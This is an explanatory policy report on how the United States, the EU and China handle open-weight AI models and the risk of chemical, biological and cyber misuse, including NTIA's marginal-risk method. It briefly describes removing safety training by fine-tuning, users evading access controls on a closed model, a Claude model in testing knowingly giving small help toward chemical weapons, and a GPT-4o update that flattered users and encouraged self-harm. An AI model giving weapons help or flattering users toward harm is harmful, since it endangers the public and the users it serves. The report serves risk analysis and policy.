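# Open-weight AI models and the rules on chemical, biological and cyber misuse in the United States, the EU and China

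## What is an open-weight model, and why is it hard to fit into misuse rules?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through an application or a programming interface (API). The United States, the European Union and China all encourage open-weight releases, but they have also written guidance or law meant to stop people from using AI to make weapons or attack computers. These two aims are hard to combine because most methods of stopping misuse depend on a company controlling access to the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without going through a company.

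### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A language model turns a prompt into an answer through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the learned numbers in those operations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, studied open weights in 2024 under a presidential order. NTIA's *Background* chapter explains that training on many examples sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. So anyone with the weights file and the code to run it has, for practical purposes, the model.

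That person can also change it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A developer might use it to add a language missing from the original training data, while someone else might use it to stop the same model from refusing dangerous requests. NTIA also mentions changes that need no new data, such as quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning (deleting some of them) and merging several models into one.

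AI models can be open to different degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets out a scale that starts with models that outsiders could not use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. The next levels, in order, are models that people can use only through a particular application, models that other software can call through an API, and models that customers can fine-tune on the developer's own servers. A model is open-weight once its weights are available for download. A few projects also release the training data and code. BigScience did this for its BLOOM model under a licence that restricts some uses, while fully open releases have no such restrictions.

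People often call all open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI by four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To qualify, a developer must release the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most popular downloadable models come with neither. The definition also complicates misuse policy, because a model whose licence forbids weapons work cannot be used for any purpose and so does not qualify as open source.

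The EU's AI Act has its own definition, which requires a free licence and public weights, architecture and usage information, but not public training data. The choice of definition matters a good deal for legal exemptions, but it has little effect on misuse, because a person with bad intentions needs only the weights.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can counter misuse in many ways. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges as they happen), monitoring after the fact, access controls, rewards for people who find flaws in the safeguards, and rapid response. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse.

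According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, scientists got around the controls that keep users in blocked regions out of Anthropic's closed model, then disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic could still see what they were doing, and it banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards afterwards. If the scientists had used a downloaded model, its developer would not have been able to see their activity.

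An AI model can have two kinds of safeguards against misuse. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Model-level safeguards are properties of the weights themselves, such as a trained habit of refusing harmful requests, or a lack of information about a dangerous subject because the developer removed it from the training data. Once a developer publishes the weights, its system-level safeguards no longer apply to copies that other people run. The model-level safeguards remain in the published weights, but users can often undo them, and how durable developers can make them is a research question.

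| Control | While the model is closed | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering prompts and answers | The developer screens every exchange | Whoever runs the model can switch the filter off |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see use on other people's machines |
| Banning users | A ban cuts off access | A ban has no effect on someone who has a copy |
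| Patching | A fix reaches all users at once | Users can ignore the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops the service | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Users can try to trick the model, but cannot edit it | Users can remove refusals by fine-tuning |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last stage of control with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when the paper appeared. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked people to switch, but it could not have recalled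 the old one. Releasing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, while a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later.

Some obstacles to misuse remain after a model's weights are released. Hosting sites can take down a file, which is enough to stop many casual users. Very large models also need expensive hardware, and NTIA observed that they are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether legal measures such as takedown requests can work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, since others lack the computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune them. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that has a stake in this conclusion because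 it releases the GLM models.

The same framework also describes a weakness in that argument. A capable team has to remove the safeguards only once, and can then republish the model for people who could never have done the work themselves. This already happens on a large scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the safety training. Hugging Face took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. The count shows that removing safeguards is a routine hobby rather than a rare skill, but it doesn't measure danger, because the tags don't indicate how capable a model is.

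This makes the steps before publication especially important. Developers can release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, so it could still have changed its mind during the earlier stages.

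### Chemical, biological and cyber misuse

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents and models that act against their users' wishes. Policy documents often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as CBRN; this report covers the chemical and biological risks, along with cyberattacks. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, developers in their own reports and government testing bodies now treat a major chemical, biological or cyber terrorist attack carried out with AI as a credible possibility.

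Testers try to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with not having the model. A model that recites a textbook gives very little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. NTIA bases its analysis on the related idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, existing open models and other tools.

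SOFX, a defence news site, reported in February 2026 that in Anthropic's own testing, two Claude models operating a computer through its graphical interface had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help to efforts toward chemical weapons. In a biological example described by WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic's systems blocked a user's request for help writing a grant application for gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more harmful. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists among its risks that a person could type an instruction in ordinary language and have a model carry out a complex cyber attack. TC260 also warns that attackers could go on to build and spread autonomous cyber weapons.

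The grant application shows that legitimate and harmful work in biology can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers it had blocked partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do. This problem is far more common in cyber work. To repair a flaw in a program, an engineer first has to find it, and often has to show that an intruder could exploit it. An attacker does the same work up to that point. Very few people have an honest reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, whereas thousands of security staff look for ways to break into systems they are paid to protect.

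This limits the safeguards a developer can build into the weights. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, though one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. They leave open whether filtering can help where harmful and useful skills are as closely linked as they are in hacking and defence. A hosted service can at least look at context, such as who the customer is and what else they have asked for, but a downloaded model has no such record unless the person running it chooses to keep one.

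### What open weights are good for

The benefits come from the same facts as the risks, and they are substantial.

The clearest benefit of open-weight models is private hosting. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending patient or customer data to the developer, and the model works even without a reliable internet connection. But the same privacy prevents the developer from seeing misuse, and no rule can let the developer monitor malicious users without also taking confidentiality away from legitimate ones.

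Adaptation matters most to people whom large developers have little commercial reason to serve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most countries and nearly all universities can realistically only adapt someone else's model or rent one.

Open models are also often cheaper to run, including for attackers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

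Open weights also make users less dependent on a supplier. The company behind a closed model can change it, raise its price or retire it, and customers who have built products on it have to adapt. A downloaded file stays as it is. This matters strategically to governments because a foreign supplier cannot switch the file off. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights counter the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries. They also point out that security teams responding to an attack can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own infrastructure, without relying on a handful of closed providers.

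Safety research also depends on open weights. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, often requires direct access to the weights, and AISI says some of its own team's work needs it. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims and attack the model with the tools a real adversary would have. TC260 sees problems with both closed and open models. It says the makers of closed models design safety rules that outsiders struggle to audit and users cannot adjust, while users of open models can weaken or remove the safety mechanisms, and nobody can repair every copy. Publishing a model allows outsiders to look for its flaws but does not guarantee that anyone will.

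The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. The difficult cases are the strongest open models, which the report estimates are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### The rules in outline

The rules differ greatly in legal force across the three blocs. The United States has voluntary measures, which include guidance from NTIA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, under an executive order of June 2026, a government review for models that reach a threshold of cyber capability. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show compliance. The European Commission describes the code's transparency and copyright chapters as open to all providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The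 safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. China has a non-binding framework and binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public. TC260 issued version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026, a year after version 2.0. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can measure companies against the framework even though it is not mandatory. A national standard for public services, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out basic safety requirements and took effect in November 2025. Rules for public services can reach a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers, but they have little effect on a person who runs the same model at home.

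## Why do the United States, the EU and China each want open models?

The US government mainly wants the world to keep building on American technology rather than Chinese. European institutions want to depend less on foreign suppliers. The Chinese government wants AI to spread quickly through its own economy, and Chinese companies use free weights to reach customers abroad who would hesitate to send data to a server in China. These aims have little to do with misuse, and the resulting policies rarely make support for open models conditional on safety.

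### The American answer to Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration valued open models because they allow private hosting, make users less dependent on suppliers and help academic research. It also thought open models could become the global standard in parts of business and research, so it wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

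The plan recommends five modest actions for open models. Officials would encourage a financial market for computing power, so that a university or startup could buy what it needs without signing a long contract with a large cloud company. They would bring more private computing, models and data into the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme for researchers, and establish that programme for the long term. The White House would publish a new research strategy, and NTIA would bring companies together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. The plan leaves developers to choose between open and closed release. None of the five actions deals with misuse, although other parts of the plan recommend national security assessments and biosecurity measures.

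The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has since gone further by helping to make open models itself. In August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative as part of the Genesis Mission, a larger programme that aims to speed up science with AI. Companies, universities and laboratories can contribute models, scientific data and test tasks. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee, an American developer of open-weight models. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* says laboratories want the weights because they may need to keep one version for years, adapt it to a specialised field and run it without depending permanently on an outside API.

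The department's launch notice gives no budget. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says the company secured the computing power and will do the training itself. Dataconomy's *DOE announces $320M for Genesis Mission AI initiative* reports more than $320 million for the wider Genesis Mission. A second American company, Reflection AI, agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

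Inside the laboratories, Genesis-Science-1 will run in a controlled system that keeps approved tools in isolated environments, records every step, and requires people to approve decisions involving safety or security. These safeguards are part of that system, so an outsider who downloads the weights will get none of them. The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledges that whoever operates the model has to design and enforce the controls. The department hopes open models will advance biology, among other fields, though the initial training areas it lists are mostly in computing, materials and energy.

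Much of the American technology industry supports the same policy. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, began with 32 signatories, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). It had 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), which interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limits on safety grounds. The signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, but not Anthropic.

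The signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the government not to interfere with lawful distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Open-weight developers can use it to catch up with stronger models.

The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This argument is reasonable for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, which the letter doesn't mention, because a hospital can't protect its patients from a new pathogen just by having the model that helped someone design it.

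Some signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out servers, so both can earn money when customers run a model that somebody else gave away. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, for coding and other business tasks on 1 December 2026. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points out that Amazon can give Ergo away and still profit from running it. Matt Wood, a senior executive at Amazon's cloud business, told Fried that the company saw a gap in the market for a capable open model from a trusted American organisation.

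Ergo's licence protects that business. Anyone may run, modify and redistribute the model under an acceptable use policy (The Rundown AI, *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). But a company that wants to sell access to Ergo needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's gross revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Those restrictions put Ergo outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. They also show that a developer can place legal conditions on a published model when it has a commercial reason to.

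Not every American strategy mentions open weights. The national security technology strategy that the White House published in August 2026 names 15 critical areas, including AI and autonomy, but its 24 pages mention neither open weights nor open-source software (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission isn't a change of policy, because the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and the White House still owed a separate AI plan. In practice the administration has helped open models more by leaving them alone than by promoting them. Its planned review of advanced models would exempt open ones, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same month in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

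### European sovereignty

EU legislators gave their reasons for favouring open source in the AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. They said that openly licensed software and models can contribute to research and innovation and offer significant growth opportunities for the European economy. They also reasoned that a developer who publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information is already fairly transparent. The Act therefore exempts open-source models from some of its duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

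The European Commission's later plans place more weight on independence. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI in general, including €20 billion for very large computing centres it calls gigafactories. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 addresses openness more directly, encouraging a "buy European" approach, especially in the public sector, with a focus on open-source AI. In January 2026 the Commission began consulting on a strategy for open digital ecosystems. It said that reliance on suppliers outside the EU narrows users' choice and makes digital infrastructure harder to control.

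Much less public money goes specifically to open models. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres building open multilingual models, started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million.

Europe's best-known open models come from Mistral, a private company in Paris. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, on text in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights, which it released in late October. Mistral advertises the model as a way for customers to run "sovereign AI" on their own machines. In August, it presented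 open models as part of what Europe needs to control its AI future.

This independence is limited, since Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors from Nvidia, an American company. Franzen also expected Mistral to release the weights under its own licence, but the AI Act gives its favourable treatment only to models under free and open-source licences. Europe's leading open-weight model could therefore serve the Commission's aim of sovereignty without qualifying as open source under European law.

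Mistral also stresses cyber defence in its marketing. It trained Large 4 further during the preview, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A government could use such a model to protect its networks without relying on an American service, but the extra training may be just as useful to attackers.

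### China's plans at home and abroad

Chinese policy treats open source as a way to get AI into ordinary use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI Plus" guidelines that call for new kinds of AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, across fields such as industry, consumer services and public administration. Free models help meet these targets because a factory or a county government can adapt one without paying a developer for every use.

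In the guidelines, the State Council promises to support open-source AI communities and says it wants Chinese projects to gain international influence. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and recognise them as staff achievements, which gives researchers a career reason to publish. The Communist Party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) call for carrying out AI Plus in full.

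China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is addressed to other countries, at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. It proposes cross-border open-source communities and shared platforms, so that countries can avoid duplicating investment and more of them can afford to use AI. It is more explicit about safety than the open-model passage in the American plan, since it calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and limits its call for free exchange to "non-sensitive" resources. However, the plan is not binding and does not define which resources are sensitive. China's safety framework later named several risks specific to open models.

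Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish their models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing quickly, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented staff. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it can profit from hosting its free Qwen models, as Amazon can with Ergo.

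Publishing weights also helps Chinese companies with two problems that American developers don't have. Many foreign companies would not send confidential data to China, but they can run a Chinese model on servers they control. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to serve many customers itself, but users who download a model supply their own chips. Just Security argues that China's progress in open-weight AI has shown the limits of a strategy based on controlling access to such technology.

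Open models appeal most to countries that have neither leading developers nor much computing power. In an opinion piece, *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the venture capital firm Foundation Capital describes China as offering emerging markets models that they can run on their own hardware, adapt to their own languages and own outright. The firm has an investor's interest in the debate, but its description matches the themes of China's governance plan.

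### How far Chinese models have spread

Two large studies from 2025 show how quickly adoption of Chinese open models grew. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, studied its own traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open models handled about 1% of the weekly volume in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with an average of 13% over the year.

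Neither number is a share of all AI use. One person or automated program can download a model many times, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers willing to switch between models. Both studies also miss what people do with models on their own machines, where much of the commercial value lies and misuse is hardest to see. The direction is still clear. By October 2026, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* called Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI.

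Quality helps explain this. Amazon (2026) published test results for Ergo and its competitors, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table shows results for five of the tests, along with the highest score on each among the closed models Amazon included.

| Test (higher is better) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Ergo (US) | Mistral Large 4 (EU) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
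| Amazon's internal software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 76.4 |

Ergo was the best open model on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi led the open models on eight of the nine public ones. Kimi's lead is more convincing because Amazon ran many of these tests itself and had an incentive to present Ergo well. Mistral describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding, which does not fit these results.

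Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) in July that companies worried about their AI bills were moving towards cheaper open models. American buyers can now choose open models from Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, Arcee and Reflection, and possible US restrictions on Chinese AI companies give them another reason to consider these alternatives to Chinese models. The figures from 2025 may therefore overstate China's current position among American businesses, and they are weak evidence of its position in the rest of the world.

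### Would American leadership make open models safer?

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States has both strategic and safety reasons to keep producing open-weight models, although the two aims are usually treated as competing. Most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and an American ban would not remove them. Closed American models cannot fully replace them either, because many customers want something cheap that they can modify and host themselves. In the paper's account, if the United States withdrew, the world would use models whose safety the United States had no part in.

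Hedlin argues that the United States is best placed to make open models safer because it leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. American developers could find ways to remove dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, or to build guardrails that users cannot easily strip out, and spread these methods through new releases. The government could also share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

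The United States also has a diplomatic reason to want strong open models of its own. If only China published frontier open-weight models, an American proposal to regulate them would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. If both countries had strong open models, the two governments would be making comparable commitments by agreeing to regulate them.

Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards. Hedlin also proposes that agencies that benefit from hosting their own models favor secure American open models when they buy, and that leading closed-model companies consider selling the right to train on their outputs so that open-weight developers can catch up legally.

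The weakest premise in the case for American leadership in open models is that durable safeguards will exist. Hedlin accepts that users can often remove today's guardrails easily, and Tech Policy Press notes that this sometimes takes only minutes. Filtering the training data looks more promising for biology than for hacking. Unless safeguards can survive fine-tuning, American leadership would mean more capable open models from a different country, with much the same risk of misuse.

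Even a good method of protecting American models would not stop an attacker from downloading an equally capable Chinese model that lacks the same protection. For Hedlin's plan to reduce the danger, Chinese developers would have to adopt the American methods, or their models would have to fall so far behind that attackers preferred the safer American ones. The first seems more likely, especially if the methods cost little and do not make models less useful. The payment scheme could help test whether the safeguards work before much money is spent: the government could try to strip them from each model and pay only if they held.

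The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that an economy with many open models will find security flaws and safety problems faster. This is plausible, but faster discovery mainly benefits later models and users who choose to upgrade.

### What each bloc would lose by restricting release

Restricting open weights would hurt the United States abroad, and would hurt organisations that need to hold a model themselves, including the Energy Department's own laboratories. The country would still have the strongest models, because its best ones are closed, and some American companies might gain customers at home. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them. Restrictions would also do only a limited amount for safety, because most leading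 open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are beyond the reach of US rules.

The EU has fewer models to restrict than the United States or China. Hedlin cites a count of significant AI models developed in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and one from France. A rule that kept Mistral from publishing its strongest models would take away much of what distinguishes it from larger American competitors. If the EU also restricted foreign open models, European hospitals and public agencies would have to rely more on closed services from the United States, a dependence the Commission is trying to reduce.

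China probably has the most to lose overseas. Without open models, its companies would have to persuade foreign customers to send data to Chinese services, and its government would have much less technology to share with poorer countries, as it has offered to do. The loss at home would be smaller, because Chinese companies could still supply AI Plus through hosted services.

These losses would be smaller if the blocs restricted models together, because none would lose customers to the others. They would also be smaller if the restrictions covered only some models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises treating openness as a goal in itself and proposes deciding how far to open each model according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of its use. Most small businesses and researchers could then keep the models they rely on. Governments would find this system harder to accept for the most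 capable models, because those are the ones that win foreign users and reduce dependence on rivals, but they are also the most likely to be dangerous.

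## How do NTIA and NIST judge the extra risk of releasing weights?

Both agencies judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. NTIA used the idea in 2024 to advise the government on whether to restrict open weights, and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. NIST used it to advise developers on managing misuse of their own models, and left them to decide how much risk to accept. The method works well for a single release but badly for a long series, because each new model can look harmless compared with the one before.

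### NTIA's task and definition

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. The department then had to report to the president on the models' risks and benefits and recommend policies. NTIA, which did this work for the department, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that July.

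The order covered only what it called dual-use foundation models. These have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task. They also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples include models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make CBRN weapons and models that automate powerful cyberattacks. A model with safeguards can still meet the definition, which makes sense for open-weight models because users can often remove the safeguards.

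The definition's size limit was a poor guide to danger, because it could exclude a model that was more capable, or more useful for making a weapon, than one it included. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some AI tools for designing proteins or DNA had only hundreds of millions of parameters.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it passed three comparisons:

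- Models with public weights must create more of it than similar models without public weights.
- They must create more of it than other technology, such as search engines, and than AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
- Future open models must create more of it than the open models people already have.

The comparison with existing open models matters most when a government considers restricting weights, because no restriction can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

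### The answer depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is a difference between two forecasts:

*marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if the developer does not*

Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage a successful attack causes. Releasing the weights could lead more people to try, help more of them succeed, or make successful attacks more damaging. The baseline is the harm forecast without the release. It is hard to check because, once the weights are out, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

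In this example with invented numbers, an amateur attempting an attack has an 8% chance of success with a new open model. The table shows how much the model adds to the chance of success, depending on what the amateur would have used instead.

| What the amateur would otherwise use | Chance of success without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 1% | 7 points |
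| A closed model, whose safeguards sometimes fail | 4% | 4 points |
| The best existing open model | 6% | 2 points |

All three answers are correct. Someone worried about the release could say that the attack is eight times as likely to succeed with the model as with a search engine, while the developer could say that the release adds only 2 points to the chance of success. NTIA's definition requires a risk to pass every comparison, so the smallest difference in effect decides whether the risk qualifies.

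The figure for the closed model depends on its safeguards as well as its ability. If the company running it let its filters weaken, so that the amateur succeeded 7% of the time, the new open model would add just 1 point by that comparison, even though the open model would be no safer than before. NTIA considered it unclear how much harder it would be to trick future closed models into helping with CBRN weapons than to modify open ones to do so.

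Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the academic case for this approach in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that analysts first name a specific threat and establish the risk and defences that exist without open models. Analysts would then look for evidence that open models add to that risk, and ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. They found that research at the time was not enough to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

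NTIA used marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, partly because this keeps a government from restricting open models more tightly than other technology that is just as dangerous. But it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe.

### Small increases add up

That warning matters because the baseline changes as developers release models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of success before anyone publishes an open model. Five developers then release one model each, and each release raises the attacker's chance by another 2 percentage points.

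| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Added over the last open model | Added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

If every developer treats an increase of 3 points as unacceptable, all five models pass. Yet the attacker's chance of success has tripled, from 5% to 15%. Each assessment was honest and correctly calculated, but each release became part of the baseline for the next, so none included the full 10-point increase.

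One remedy is to keep the original 5% as a fixed baseline, which captures the whole increase but can overstate the part due to open models. If better closed models and search engines would have raised the attacker's chance to 8% over the same period anyway, open models are responsible for 7 of the 10 points. The fair comparison is with what the attacker could do today if nobody had published any of the five models. That becomes harder to estimate with every year of releases, because fewer people still work without open models.

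Developers can reasonably reply that withholding a model does little if a rival soon publishes an equal one. If the fifth developer holds its model back and a rival publishes an equal one a month later, the attacker's chance still reaches 15%, only a month later. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon do this, withholding prevents an expected 0.2 percentage points of risk rather than 2, not counting the value of the delay. NTIA likewise argued that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them. This argument is stronger now that most leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

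But all five developers can correctly make this reply even though together they still add 10 points. It is really an argument for them to agree to hold back together. It also holds only if the rival would have got there alone. Open-weight developers study each other's models and can train on their outputs, so a release may be the reason a rival catches up. A delay can also be useful, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the extra months to find and repair flaws.

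How much the moving baseline matters depends on who is deciding, and about what. A company deciding about one model can reasonably compare it with the last open model and with whatever its rivals are about to publish. A government writing a rule for a whole class of models should compare a future with those models to a future without them. NTIA was considering this kind of decision, since it discussed whether to restrict a future set of models. Its comparison with existing open models would show a difference of 10 points if applied once, before the first of the five releases. A government that applied the same comparison to each release would find a difference of 2 points five times, and might never act.

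### What NTIA found on weapons and cyberattacks

NTIA gave two reasons why public weights might add to the risk from CBRN weapons. First, more people can get an open model, including people who could neither build one nor trick a closed one into helping, and they can fine-tune it on specialist data. Second, modified copies and instructions for misusing them can spread without the developer knowing.

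In 2024, though, the agency judged that no existing model, open or closed, helped people with these tasks more than information on the internet already did. It thought this might change with models that were much better at multi-step reasoning, or that had been trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons data. It worried separately about biological design tools, which can produce new designs, whereas language models mostly pass on existing information.

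Information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon. Someone with a design for a pathogen or a toxin still needs expertise, equipment and materials to produce it. NTIA therefore wanted researchers to study the whole process, and to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately. A language model doesn't change who can get the materials, and access to them varies by type of weapon. Anyone can buy many of the ingredients of a chemical weapon from an industrial supplier, for example, but few people can get enriched uranium.

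The claim that no model gave any uplift went further than the evidence. NTIA warned that earlier tests might not have covered every open model, or every closed model whose weights a developer might later publish. The claim also described mid-2024, and developers and government testing bodies have since begun to treat a major AI-assisted attack as a credible possibility.

NTIA could not say how much open weights added to the risk of cyberattacks, and thought the answer probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. An attacker could use an open model to write phishing emails, clone voices, generate malware or look for flaws in software. A group that runs attacks regularly would also have good data for fine-tuning the model. The agency thought open weights might add the most risk in the near term through phishing and other forms of deception.

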